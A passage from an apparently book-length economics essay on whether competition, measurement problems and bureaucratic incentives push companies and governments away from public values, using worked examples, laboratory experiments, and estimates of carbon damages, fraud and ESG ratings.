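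Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, applies similar reasoning to conduct that people condemn, such as employing children. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct and will pay more for it when they are richer. When a rival hires children, its costs fall and prices drop, so owners who employ only adults earn less. They then become less willing to pay for ethical conduct, and some will start hiring children well before their firms are at risk of closing.

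Shleifer also finds selection inside governments. In some countries, senior officials auction posts that offer opportunities to collect bribes. Honest candidates cannot afford these posts because they would have only a salary to pay from. The posts go to the people who expect to collect the most, so an agency can fill up with officials who were already willing to take bribes when they joined.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the most sweeping version of this argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He describes what he calls multipolar traps, in which one competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing something they all value, and the others must do the same or lose to it. They end up in the same relative positions, but all worse off. His examples include arms races, fish farms that share a lake, and governments that cut taxes to attract business. Alexander fears that competition will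 eventually destroy most of what people care about unless something powerful enough to stop it takes charge. His examples show that very different competitions can share this structure, but not how often competitors escape it.

### Two coach companies

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, run coaches between the same two towns. Each spends $3,000 a week on its depot and vehicles, and $8 per passenger, including $2 for exhaust filters that protect households along the road. At a fare of $12, each carries 1,000 passengers a week and makes a profit of $1,000. Birch then removes its filters and cuts its fare to $10.

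| | Alder's passengers | Alder's weekly profit | Birch's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies use filters and charge $12 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Birch removes its filters and charges $10, and 600 passengers switch | 400 | −$1,400 | $3,400 |
| Alder also charges $10, but keeps its filters | 1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| Alder removes its filters as well | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

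Once Birch has cut its fare, Alder loses money if it keeps the filters, whether or not it matches the cut. Its owner has to remove them or close when her savings run out. With the same 1,000 passengers, the filters cost her $2,000 a week at either fare. At $12, she made $1,000 a week with them and could have made $3,000 without them. At $10, she could make only $1,000 without them, so keeping them loses her $1,000 a week. This is an extreme case of Shleifer's point about income, since she may care about the households as much as ever but can no longer pay for the filters.

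Both companies end up with the profit they started with, while passengers save $2 a trip and the households breathe the fumes. A law requiring filters on all coaches would therefore cost neither owner anything in the end, and Alder's owner would have good reason to ask for such a law.

All of this happens only if Birch lowers its fare. If Birch removed its filters but kept charging $12, it would make $3,000 a week and Alder could carry on as before. With only two companies on the road, Birch's owner might well prefer that, because a fare cut would leave him with $1,000 once Alder matched it. A price war would be much more likely if there were ten companies, since any one of them could start it.

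Even without a price war, investors can put pressure on Alder through the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales describe. Shleifer argues that competition for capital also encouraged companies to manipulate their reported earnings during the technology boom of the late 1990s. A company with an inflated share price could raise money cheaply and use its shares to buy other companies, including those whose honest accounts had left them at risk of takeover. Some young firms that paid their running costs by issuing shares might not have survived without creative accounting.

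### When competition punishes bad conduct

Removing the filters lowered Birch's costs, but some bad conduct raises them. Shleifer compares two kinds of bribe. An importer who bribes a customs officer to charge less duty saves money, so his rivals must bribe too or lose sales. The officer and the importer both gain, so neither has a reason to report the other. An importer who has to pay a bribe for a permit he is legally owed is worse off, so he has a reason to complain. Competition between importers spreads bribes that evade duty but not bribes for permits that should be free, although the auctioning of government posts can still spread those.

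The economist Gary Becker made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), and Shleifer acknowledges that it is closely related to his own. An employer who refuses to hire Black workers has a smaller pool to choose from, so he must pay more for the same skills or accept less skilled staff. A rival without his prejudice has lower costs and can take his customers. The reasoning is the same as in the coach example, but here competition favours the better employer. Becker also saw that the argument can fail when white customers will pay extra for white staff, because an employer can then profit from discriminating whatever his own views are.

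Competition thus puts pressure on any preference that costs money, whether a scruple or a prejudice. Whether this leads organisations away from collectively held values depends partly on what those values are. Shleifer points out that the dominant ethic in some times and places has been racist or antisemitic. He also warns that child labour, which people in rich countries condemn, may be the alternative to malnutrition for some poor families. He explains why condemned practices spread but does not settle whether people are right to condemn them.

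### Whether customers choose the cheaper company

Alder's passengers cared only about the fare. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) used a laboratory market to test whether buyers behave like this. Sellers could make a product cheaply in a way that harmed a third party, or spend more to reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers persistently avoided the harm, and the more responsible products sold at a higher price. This generally held when the researchers changed features of the market.

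A scrupulous company does not need every customer to be like this. If Alder keeps its filters and its $12 fare while Birch charges $10, it makes $4 on each passenger towards its fixed costs of $3,000, so it can break even with 750 of the route's 2,000 passengers, or 38%. The two companies could then both survive by serving different people. The economist John Thanassoulis reaches a related result in a theoretical model, in which markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to new competitors by specialising in a niche, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction.

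Employees can also help pay for good conduct. If Alder matched the $10 fare and kept its filters, it would lose $1,000 a week. A staff of 20 could cover the loss if each person accepted $50 a week less in pay, or worked well enough to be worth $50 a week more than an employee at Birch. People who dislike fumes might do this for a while, but either option would be a large sacrifice for a coach driver.

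Customers and employees can reward only the conduct they know about, and Shleifer doubts that most buyers would care anyway. He thinks people want cheaper shoes, and that a subcontractor in a poor country who refuses to employ children cannot stay in business long enough for buyers' tastes to change. But a company with a famous brand, such as Nike, can charge extra for its name, so it can afford better working conditions, and protesters can threaten its reputation. Shleifer therefore expects moral pressure to work best where competition is weakest.

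He is more hopeful about the long run. He argues that competition drives economic growth, and that richer societies spend more on good conduct, both as shoppers and through their governments. Bartling, Valero and Weber tested part of this claim in another laboratory market and found that raising buyers' incomes increased the share of responsible purchases. This supports the link between income and responsible shopping, but it cannot show that growth will come soon enough to help children who are working now.

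### Experiments on markets and morality

Under the selection argument, managers can keep their values and still behave badly. Some critics of markets also claim that competition changes people's values or their willingness to act on them. In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published a much-discussed test of this claim in *Science*. Participants could take money and let the experimenters gas a laboratory mouse, or refuse the money and save the mouse. The mice were left over from research and would have died if nobody had intervened.

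In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted €10 to let a mouse die, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. Another 72 people bargained in buyer-seller pairs over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In these pairs, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less, as did 76% of sellers in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. However, 22% of traders in the pairs and 24% in the larger market never made a deal, according to *Markets Tempt*, a web page that quotes their paper.

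Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argue that Falk and Szech had their comparison backwards. Someone choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate takes the prices as given and decides alone, much like the people Falk and Szech treated as outside a market. Haggling in pairs is less typical of modern shopping. They also prefer to compare the share of mice that died, which was almost the same, at 46% for people deciding alone and 48% for pairs.

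Falk and Szech replied that a deal takes two willing people. If people in pairs had behaved as they did alone, both would have been willing only 21% of the time (0.459 × 0.459), and far fewer mice would have died. Breyer and Weimann answered that two people can agree whenever their minimum prices add up to €20 or less. Someone who wanted at least €12 could still make a deal with someone who wanted at least €5. The 21% benchmark is therefore too low, but Breyer and Weimann do not calculate the right one.

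Their most damaging objection is that the two situations differed in several ways at once. People deciding alone chose once, while pairs played ten rounds and the experimenters paid them for one drawn at random. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the researchers give 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows the share who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

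| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41% | 69% |
| Two people bargain | 42% | 75% |

Comparing one person in one round with two people over ten rounds reproduces Falk and Szech's result, but bargaining makes no significant difference when the number of rounds is the same. Repetition seems to have caused most of the gap. Part of its effect comes from scoring the ten-round versions, as Falk and Szech did, by the lowest sum that a person would accept in any round, so a single lapse could determine a person's score. When the researchers used each person's median instead, the share was about 57% with or without bargaining, still well above 41%.

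This is not very reassuring about business, because a purchasing manager faces the same temptation week after week, but so does an official in an agency with no competitors. Bartling and colleagues accept that markets may sometimes erode moral values, and they cite the 2015 laboratory market as possible evidence.

### Forty-five versions of one question

An experiment with mice and another with leprosy patients might give different answers because they were designed differently. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues tested how much design matters by asking 45 research teams to study independently whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each team designed an online experiment with a competitive version and a control, and 18,123 people each took part in one experiment. In one design, people earned money for each puzzle they claimed to have solved, and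 in the competitive version they earned a bonus for claiming more than a rival. Another measured how much people gave to charity after a task, which was a contest in the competitive version.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was −0.085 in Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread among individuals. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.085 means that a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than a random person from the control group about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

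Results differed between the designs far more than chance would explain. The true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.17 to 0.19 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in nearly a third of such designs. Huber and colleagues calculate that one design picked at random could plausibly give any result from −0.48 to 0.31. They found no clear average effect in the half of the designs that other teams rated higher for quality. All the participants were strangers working online, so the results may not hold for colleagues competing for a promotion.

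In 26 of the 45 designs, behaving badly could help a participant win. This made no clear difference, though there were too few designs to rule one out. No participant went out of business for behaving well, and none could expand by behaving badly. In Falk and Szech's market, each trader could buy or sell at most one mouse a round, whereas a company without scruples might grow until it served everyone. These experiments are good evidence against the idea that competing makes most people much less moral, but they barely test the selection argument, in which Birch could take over the road even if Alder's owner never changed.

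### Rules that bind every competitor

A law that requires filters on every coach would return both companies to a $12 fare and a $1,000 profit. Good intentions alone would not be enough, because each owner would have to trust the other to fit filters voluntarily. Companies that develop AI face a similar problem when a safety pledge would slow one of them but not its rivals.

Even with the law, Birch could still save $2,000 a week by secretly disconnecting its filters. If inspectors had a one-in-ten chance of catching it in any week, the fine would have to be more than $20,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Shleifer expects governments with weak powers of enforcement to fail to stop such cheating, and he thinks this partly explains why child labour and corruption persist where they are illegal. Each company that gets away with cheating also puts more pressure on honest ones to cheat. Rich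 countries ban child labour and have much less of it than poor countries, although their higher incomes also reduce families' need to send children to work.

### When selection bites

The size of the saving matters a great deal. If filters cost 20 cents a passenger instead of $2, Birch could remove them, cut its fare to $11.80 and still make $1,000 a week. Alder could match that fare, keep its filters and make $800, so its owner would not need to close. Selection this weak would be slow, and luck or better management could easily outweigh it.

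Economists disagree about whether competition worsens the behaviour of companies that remain profitable. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) examine the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will". In their model, intense competition does not change how profitable suppliers behave if those suppliers judge actions by their consequences. Shleifer expects the same suppliers to behave worse, because he assumes that people who earn less will give up less money to act ethically. Dewatripont and Tirole agree that competition may lower the standards of non-profits and highly ethical suppliers, and suggest that both may need protection.

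Competitive pressure to ignore shared values should be strongest where doing so saves more than the profit margin, rivals can expand quickly, customers cannot see the harm or do not mind it, and nobody enforces a rule against it. A subcontractor sewing shoes in a poor country may face all of these conditions, while a rich university faces few of them. Shleifer thinks that competition for professors and students pushes universities towards commercial sport and research, but that a large endowment lets a university resist for longer.

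Weak competition gives leaders a choice, but they may choose badly, as DuPont's did. Differences in what owners want should therefore matter most in companies with profits to spare. If a rival can undercut the fare by $2, even a devoted owner could not keep the filters for long without help from passengers, staff or the law.

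## How far companies depart from public values, and how it is measured

DuPont's record with PFOA shows that a company can profit from serious harm, and the selection argument explains why others might do the same, but neither shows how often this happens. Researchers have priced the harm that companies do to outsiders, estimated how many companies break the law, and scored companies on what the public is thought to want. Others have measured the benefits that companies create but cannot charge for, which critics usually leave out.

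### The cost of carbon emissions

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, so researchers can apply one price per tonne to every company. In *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages*, Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2023) did this for about 15,000 listed companies. They multiplied each company's direct emissions, such as those from its own furnaces and vehicles, by the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm one more tonne does through floods, failed crops, extreme heat and other effects. They used the Biden administration's figure of $190 a tonne, then divided each company's total by its operating profit.

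Borenstein (2023) notes in *Study reveals how much carbon damage would cost corporations if they paid* that the study does not name individual companies, so this example uses an invented haulage company. It emits 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and makes an annual operating profit of $100 million. At $190 a tonne, its emissions cause $38 million of damage a year, equal to 38% of its operating profit.

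Damages averaged 44% of operating profit across all the companies, but the median was only 3.6%, according to the University of Mannheim's *Corporate Emissions Inflict Significant Costs on Society* (2023). A few very heavy emitters raised the average. Utilities, energy, transport and materials such as steel together caused 89% of the damage. Utilities averaged damages of more than twice their profits, while banks and insurers averaged less than 1%.

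Dividing by profit also inflates the average. If the haulage company has a bad year and its profit falls to $10 million, its damages rise from 38% of profit to 380%, even though the damages themselves have not changed. The researchers left out companies that made a loss and trimmed the most extreme results, but companies with very small profits could still pull the average up. Average damages were 3.1% of revenue.

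This method puts a monetary value on harm to anyone, including foreigners and people not yet born. It does not use public opinion on climate change, so it avoids the problems of opinion polls, but the result depends heavily on the price per tonne. At $51 a tonne, which the Obama administration used, the average would fall to about 12% of profit. At $250, which includes some damages left out of the $190 figure, it would rise to about 58%.

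The emissions data are a further source of error. Most companies do not report their emissions, so the researchers relied mainly on estimates by S&P Trucost, a data company. Companies that do report them seldom have the figures checked. A later summary, *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?* (2025), gives the average for US companies as 18.5% of profit in one place and 25.7% in another, without explaining the difference.

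### Who is to blame for the emissions

The economist Paul Romer told Borenstein that the estimates were useful, but only without "the moralistic framing and induced urge to punish". He gave the example of his recent move from New York to Boston. The removal van's emissions counted as the moving company's carbon damages, but the emissions from his own trip with some books were not attributed to anyone. If people used the figures to put the moving company out of business, he would drive all his belongings himself and the climate would be no better off. He said he would prefer a switch to carbon-free fuel.

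Greenstone and colleagues accept much of this. They say they cannot use their data to divide responsibility between companies and their customers, and that they call the damages "corporate" only because the emissions come from companies' activities.

Romer is right that a high figure does not show that a company has behaved badly, but his move still imposed an external cost. The figures are therefore better evidence about the market as an institution, in which most emitters pay little or nothing for the harm they cause, than about any one organisation within it.

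Comparing companies in the same business reveals more about the organisations, because their customers want much the same thing. Among diesel railways, Greenstone and colleagues put damages at 14.7% of profit for a company near the bottom of the range and 31% for one near the top. Some of that gap may come from differences in profit, as with the haulage company's bad year. They also calculate that if every company above its industry's median came down to it, total direct emissions would fall by 70%. This figure shows how uneven companies are, but it isn't a forecast, because a power company that burns coal could not match a cleaner rival without replacing its plants. Leuz expects some improvement from publicity alone. He told Borenstein that pollution from fracking had fallen by 10% to 15% after companies had to disclose it.

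A newer paper, *Carbon Burden* (Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2025), estimates the social cost of all the carbon that US companies will emit in future, discounted to the present. The cost equals 131% of the companies' total stock market value, and for 77% of companies it exceeds their own market value. Leaving out indirect emissions, which come from sources such as a company's suppliers and customers, lowers that share to 13%. Indirect emissions can be counted several times. For example, the fuel in a delivery van may appear in the accounts of the haulier, the oil company and the shop that sent the parcel. The drop from 77% to 13% shows how much the result for a typical company depends on the question Romer raised. An earlier version of the paper (2024) found that investors demand higher returns from companies with a larger carbon burden, but that companies bear only a small part of the burden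 this way.

### Estimating fraud that nobody found

Counting broken laws gives a different measure of misconduct, one that leaves out most carbon emissions because they are legal. Its advantage is that a legislature has already set the standard. Its weakness is that offenders hide, so the number caught doesn't show how many there are.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) found a way round this for securities fraud, in which a company misleads its investors. The method they use in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* starts from a simple relation:

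share of companies committing fraud = share caught committing fraud ÷ chance that a fraud is caught

The share of companies caught is public, but the chance of being caught has to be estimated. Dyck and colleagues did this using the downfall of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American companies. Andersen's reputation collapsed in late 2001 with the scandal at its client Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the books closely. Journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices were also scrutinising these companies.

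Suppose extra scrutiny found old frauds at six in every 100 former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny found them at two in every 100 other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny found every case, ordinary scrutiny catches one fraud in three.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They estimated a 33% chance of detection, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%, for the kinds of misconduct that auditors are best placed to notice. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that was later exposed. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives an estimate that 10% were committing securities fraud, detected or not, with a range of 7% to 14%.

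The estimate assumes that the extra scrutiny caught every fraud and that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. The scrutiny probably missed some frauds, in which case the true figure is higher. But if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest to begin with, investigators would have found more fraud among them than among companies in general, and the true figure would be lower. Dyck and colleagues checked the second assumption in several ways. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting. Between 2004 and 2006, after the special attention had faded, there was no clear difference in how often the two groups were caught.

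The estimate also depends on the detection rate. Dyck and colleagues apply the 33% rate, which comes from accounting misconduct, to all securities fraud. They measured a rate of 47% for securities fraud itself, which would lower the estimate from 10% of companies a year to 7%. They prefer the lower rate because new auditors were unlikely to uncover frauds unrelated to the accounts, which is a reasonable argument but still a judgement.

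"Fraud" here includes alleged fraud. The companies settled these cases out of court, so nobody proved that they intended to deceive. The period also included the end of a stock market boom, when fraud was unusually common. By the same method, the share was almost 15% in 2000–2001 and 7% in 2004–2005. The estimate that one in ten large companies is committing fraud may therefore not hold today.

Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud costs shareholders 1.6% of the value of American listed companies each year, or $830 billion in 2021. They assume that a company loses 25% of its value when a fraud comes out and about 11% when it stays hidden. This seems to count some losses twice, because the 25% fall happens only once, while the frauds in their data lasted about two years each.

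Securities law protects investors, so this estimate mainly measures direct misalignment, between a company and its owners. Harm to other people counts only if the company also misled its shareholders about it. When the US government charged the auction house Sotheby's with fixing prices, for example, its shareholders sued because the company had not told them that its profits depended on the scheme. The estimate does not include the customers who had overpaid, or a company that poisons a river without misleading its shareholders.

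### Scoring companies by what the public wants

JUST Capital, an American nonprofit co-founded by the investor Paul Tudor Jones, tries to measure the public's values directly. It asks Americans what a just company would do, then asks other groups of Americans to pick the most and least important items from short lists. It uses the answers to weight a yearly ranking of roughly 1,000 of the largest listed companies in the United States. Treatment of workers gets the most weight, and paying a fair wage has regularly come near the top.

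Unlike many surveys, this method makes people choose between good things. The weight given to each can decide which company ranks higher. Suppose a power company scores 90 out of 100 for pay and 30 for pollution, and a retailer scores 50 and 80. If pay and pollution count equally, the retailer ranks higher, by 65 to 60. If pay counts for 70% of the total, the power company ranks higher, by 72 to 59.

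| | Power company | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay counts for 60%, pollution for 40% | 66 | 62 |
| Pay counts for 40%, pollution for 60% | 54 | 68 |

The power company ranks first if the public cares more about pay, and the retailer does if the public cares more about pollution. Averaging the answers of people who disagree produces a single ranking, but perhaps one that few of them share. The poll also excludes people outside the United States, who may make the products or be affected by the emissions.

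The more serious limit is that a ranking only compares companies with each other. Some company has to come first even if all of them pay badly. A job-seeker can therefore use a ranking to see which company is better, but it doesn't measure how far companies in general fall short.

Investors have many more scores to choose from. Rating agencies sell them assessments of companies' environmental, social and governance records, known as ESG ratings. If these ratings measured a real quality of companies, different agencies should roughly agree, as they do on credit ratings, which assess whether a company will repay its debts. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

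Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six ESG agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in *Aggregate Confusion*. Correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. At the average correlation, one agency's ratings account for only about 29% of the variation in another's (0.54 × 0.54). Agreement was weakest on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30. The agencies often disagreed about whether a company was a leader or merely average, but they seldom gave it opposite ratings.

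To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and separated three sources of disagreement. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence. For example, one agency may judge a company's treatment of its workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue. Differences in scope accounted for 38%, as when one agency includes lobbying and another ignores it. Differences in how much weight the agencies gave each subject accounted for only 6%.

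This limits what polling can settle. A poll can help an agency decide how much weight to give to fair treatment of workers, but not whether resignations or lawsuits are better evidence of it. The public supplies the weights for rankings like JUST Capital's, but if the same pattern holds there, weights cause the least disagreement of any part of the score.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency which gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Analysts who admire a company's climate policy may score its labour record more generously, though the way agencies organise their work could produce the same pattern.

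Berg (2025) argues in a later article with the same title that the disagreement will last, because ESG ratings have no single outcome to predict. They have no equivalent of a borrower's default, which shows that a credit rating was wrong. Agencies also try to measure different things. MSCI, one of the six, rates how well a company handles environmental and social risks to its own finances, not how much harm the company does to other people.

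The scores do seem related to what at least some shoppers want. *Do Consumers Care About ESG* (2026) used records of individual retail purchases and found that companies with higher environmental and social ratings had higher local sales. The relation was stronger in richer counties and in those with more Democrats. To the extent that the ratings reflect anyone's values, they may reflect those of wealthier, Democratic-leaning shoppers.

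### What companies give away

Measuring only harm would make almost any organisation look bad, even a hospital. Defenders of business point out that companies also do a great deal of good that they are never paid for. If three people would pay up to $10, $6 and $4 for a bus ride and each pays $3, they gain $11 in total, which does not appear in the bus company's accounts.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of an innovation's value the innovating company keeps as profit. When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it can keep the saving as extra profit until rivals copy the method and prices fall. Nordhaus compared productivity growth in American business between 1948 and 2001 with the profits companies made from it. He concluded that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations and that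 most of the rest went to consumers.

He reached this figure by estimating that innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first, and that the extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year. If a new engine permanently saved $1 on a coach trip that runs once a year, the company that developed the engine would keep 7 cents in the first year, 5.6 cents in the second and 4.5 cents in the third. After ten years it would have kept 31 cents of a $10 saving, and its share would continue to fall.

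The estimate treats lower prices and better products as what people value. It covers the whole economy, so it cannot show that any particular company does more good than harm. A new drug and a new way to hide a bank charge could both raise measured output. Some of the gains came from publicly funded research rather than from the companies that sold the results. Even if innovators had kept five times the estimated share, consumers and others would still have received almost nine-tenths of the benefit. They received it largely because rivals copied the innovators, which is the best evidence for Friedman's confidence in competition.

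*An Economic View of Corporate Social Impact* (Allcott, Montanari and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) applies similar reasoning to individual companies. It defines a company's social impact as the loss to society if the company disappeared. To estimate this for 74 large companies, the researchers surveyed 3,500 people and asked, among other things, whether they would still buy from the same company if it raised its prices by 25%. Customers with good alternatives would leave, so if most would stay, the company must be worth far more to them than they pay. The researchers asked workers a similar question about a 10% pay cut. They then subtracted estimates of the harm done by carbon emissions, smoking, alcohol and sugary drinks, and gave more weight to gains for people on low incomes.

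Benefits to customers were much larger than profits, benefits to workers or external costs. Walmart's grocery business came first, contributing $151 billion a year, because it serves many poorer households who said they would find it hard to switch. Philip Morris came last, and society would be an estimated $17 billion a year better off without it. Car makers, oil companies and most airlines did more good than harm even after the researchers subtracted the cost of their carbon emissions, although the average oil company's contribution became negative when the researchers doubled the carbon price. The ratings that investors use had almost no relation to these results.

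Allcott and colleagues call the paper a proof of concept. It relies on what people say they would do and does not account for competitors that might eventually offer the same products. It also assumes that, apart from a few products such as cigarettes, people are better off with what they choose to buy. The social media experiment showed that this assumption can be wrong.

A positive total also doesn't clear a company of blame, because the company may still be doing harm it could cheaply prevent. Suppose a bus company is worth $1 million a year to its passengers and does $100,000 of harm with fumes that a $10,000 filter would prevent. Society is much better off with the company than without it, but would be better off still if the company bought the filter, and a critic can ask for the filter without suggesting that the company close.

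### How systematic the gap is

Carbon emissions come closest to showing that companies *systematically* depart from public values, a claim that requires a mechanism, a frequency and a feasible alternative. Companies in most places pay less than the full cost of their emissions, so they share a reason to emit too much, and the cleaner companies in an industry show that at least some of the emissions are avoidable. But the same data count against extending the claim to companies in general, because direct emissions did damage worth less than 3.6% of profit for half of the listed companies in the study. The figures support a narrower claim about a few industries in which the harm is large and companies don't pay for it.

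An estimated tenth of large companies commit fraud in an average year, far too many to blame on a few bad managers. Two frauds in three go undetected, which helps explain why managers take the risk. The share of companies that commit fraud at some time over a decade must be higher than a tenth, because different companies are involved in different years. Still, most companies do not commit fraud in any one year, and those that do mainly cheat their own shareholders.

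Both estimates also include only harms that researchers know how to count, such as carbon emissions, which have a price per tonne, and securities fraud, which leads to lawsuits. Nobody has a comparable figure for misleading advertising, humiliating work or chemicals whose effects are still unknown, so the total harm could be much larger than these estimates. The net effect could also be better than critics assume, because the gains Nordhaus estimated are spread across nearly all consumers.

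### Why there is no single index

Combining all this into one number for each company can mislead, as airlines show. Transport companies do carbon damage that averages more than their entire profit, which makes them look among the worst in the economy. Yet most airlines in Allcott and colleagues' sample do more good than harm. Both results can be right, because the first compares the damage with what the owners earn and the second compares it with what passengers gain. If companies keep only a small part of the value they create, profit is a poor guide to the good they do.

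Anyone building an index would have to choose between these comparisons and decide what baseline to judge the company against. The baseline could be a world without the company, its cleanest rival, the law, or the best the company could have done at a reasonable cost. A cigarette maker that tells its investors the truth would have a perfect record on fraud but the lowest score on social impact. No calculation shows how much honest reporting would make up for a case of lung cancer, and a vote may not settle such questions either, as the bus town found.

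Turning the answers into an official score would create the problem that the English hospitals had with waiting times. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would discourage people from finding a better one. They still think the existing ratings contain some useful information. Separate figures for emissions, pay and legal penalties would be harder to present as a judgement of the whole company, and readers who care mostly about pay could look at that figure. Separate figures would also show when a company had improved one by worsening another, which an average hides.

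## Whether governments do what their publics want

Economists and sociologists have found several reasons why public agencies and elected governments may depart from public values even though they have no shareholders to enrich. Officials may gain from a larger budget, regulators may come to serve the companies they regulate, and leaders may care more about keeping an organisation alive than about its purpose. The pursuit of profit may therefore not be the main reason organisations depart from public values.

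### Officials who enlarge their budgets

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, set out the argument about budgets in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that an official's pay, rank and influence grow with her budget, so she tries to make it as large as possible. The legislature that funds her agency knows roughly what the service is worth but not what it costs to provide. Since the agency is usually the only supplier, it can offer one package of work at one price, which the legislature must accept or go without.

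Suppose a town's road department can resurface a mile of road for $65,000. Resurfacing the worst mile is worth $100,000 to residents, and each further mile is worth $10,000 less than the one before.

| Miles resurfaced | Value to residents | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $190,000 | $130,000 | $60,000 |
| 4 | $340,000 | $260,000 | $80,000 |
| 6 | $450,000 | $390,000 | $60,000 |
| 8 | $520,000 | $520,000 | $0 |

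The town should stop at four miles, because the fifth is worth less than it costs. But the department offers either eight miles for $520,000 or nothing, and the council has no clear reason to refuse because it doesn't know what four miles would cost. The department does good work at the lowest possible cost, but it does twice as much as it should, and residents end up no better off than if it had done none.

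Some of the best evidence comes from Oregon, where school boards needed local voters to approve their budgets. If voters refused, spending fell back to a level set by law, which in some districts was too low to keep the schools open. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal found that boards with a very low fallback won larger budgets, as Niskanen's theory predicts when voters' only alternative is very bad.

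The theory is weaker where the legislature can bargain. A council can audit the road department, ask for the price of four miles, or find out what the next town pays. Officials may also gain less from growth than Niskanen assumed. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found little relation between the growth of US federal agencies and their employees' pay. Niskanen later accepted that officials care mostly about the money left over once they have done the work, which implies that they pad costs more than they build surplus roads.

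### Public service motivation

Niskanen's model also seems to leave out any interest officials have in the services they provide, such as roads. In 1990 James Perry and Lois Wise used the term "public service motivation" for the motives that draw people to public institutions in particular, such as a wish to serve the community. These motives can affect how well people work. Nicola Bellé asked nurses at an Italian public hospital to assemble surgical kits, and those who had met people who benefited from such kits did more and better work.

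The sort of person drawn to public jobs varies between countries. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had Indian students roll dice in private and paid them according to the scores they reported. Students who seemed to have cheated were more likely to want a government job. Researchers in Denmark ran a similar test and found that the more honest students preferred public service. One would expect this difference from Shleifer's account of officials who buy their posts to collect bribes.

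Dedication also does not remove the pressure for larger budgets. A nurse who believes in her clinic will ask for more money for it, perhaps more insistently than one who only wants promotion. She may also be no better at judging whether the town would rather spend it on schools.

### Regulators who come to serve the regulated

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, a pattern political scientists call regulatory capture. Suppose a limit on taxi licences costs each of a town's 100,000 residents $5 a year in higher fares, and ten taxi firms share the resulting $500,000. Each firm gains $50,000, enough to justify hiring a lawyer and donating to campaigns. Few residents would give up an evening to save $5, and most will never learn why fares went up. A politician who supports the limit therefore gains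 donations and loses few votes.

Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states. It had not admitted any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. California regulated flights within the state more lightly, and in the 1960s a ticket between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost less than half as much as one for a similar distance on the east coast.

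But the airlines also provide a strong objection to Stigler's theory. Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978, although most of the large carriers opposed this, and the board that had regulated them later closed. Clean air laws are also hard to explain with Stigler's theory, since they impose heavy costs on a few companies to benefit millions of people who each gain a little. The political scientist James Q. Wilson credited such laws to campaigners and politicians who make their names by drawing attention to a harm.

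Capture is also easier to allege than to prove. When the team that DuPont and West Virginia's regulator jointly appointed raised the safe limit for PFOA, the state's officials may have wanted to please a large employer, or they may have relied on the company's scientists because they had no comparable experts. A ban on regulators taking jobs in the industry might help in the first case, but in the second the state would need to hire toxicologists.

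### Leaders who put the organisation first

The German sociologist Robert Michels studied his country's Social Democratic Party because it was committed to democracy. He reasoned that if a few leaders controlled even that party, small groups of leaders would control almost any large organisation. In *Political Parties* (1911), he called this tendency the "iron law of oligarchy".

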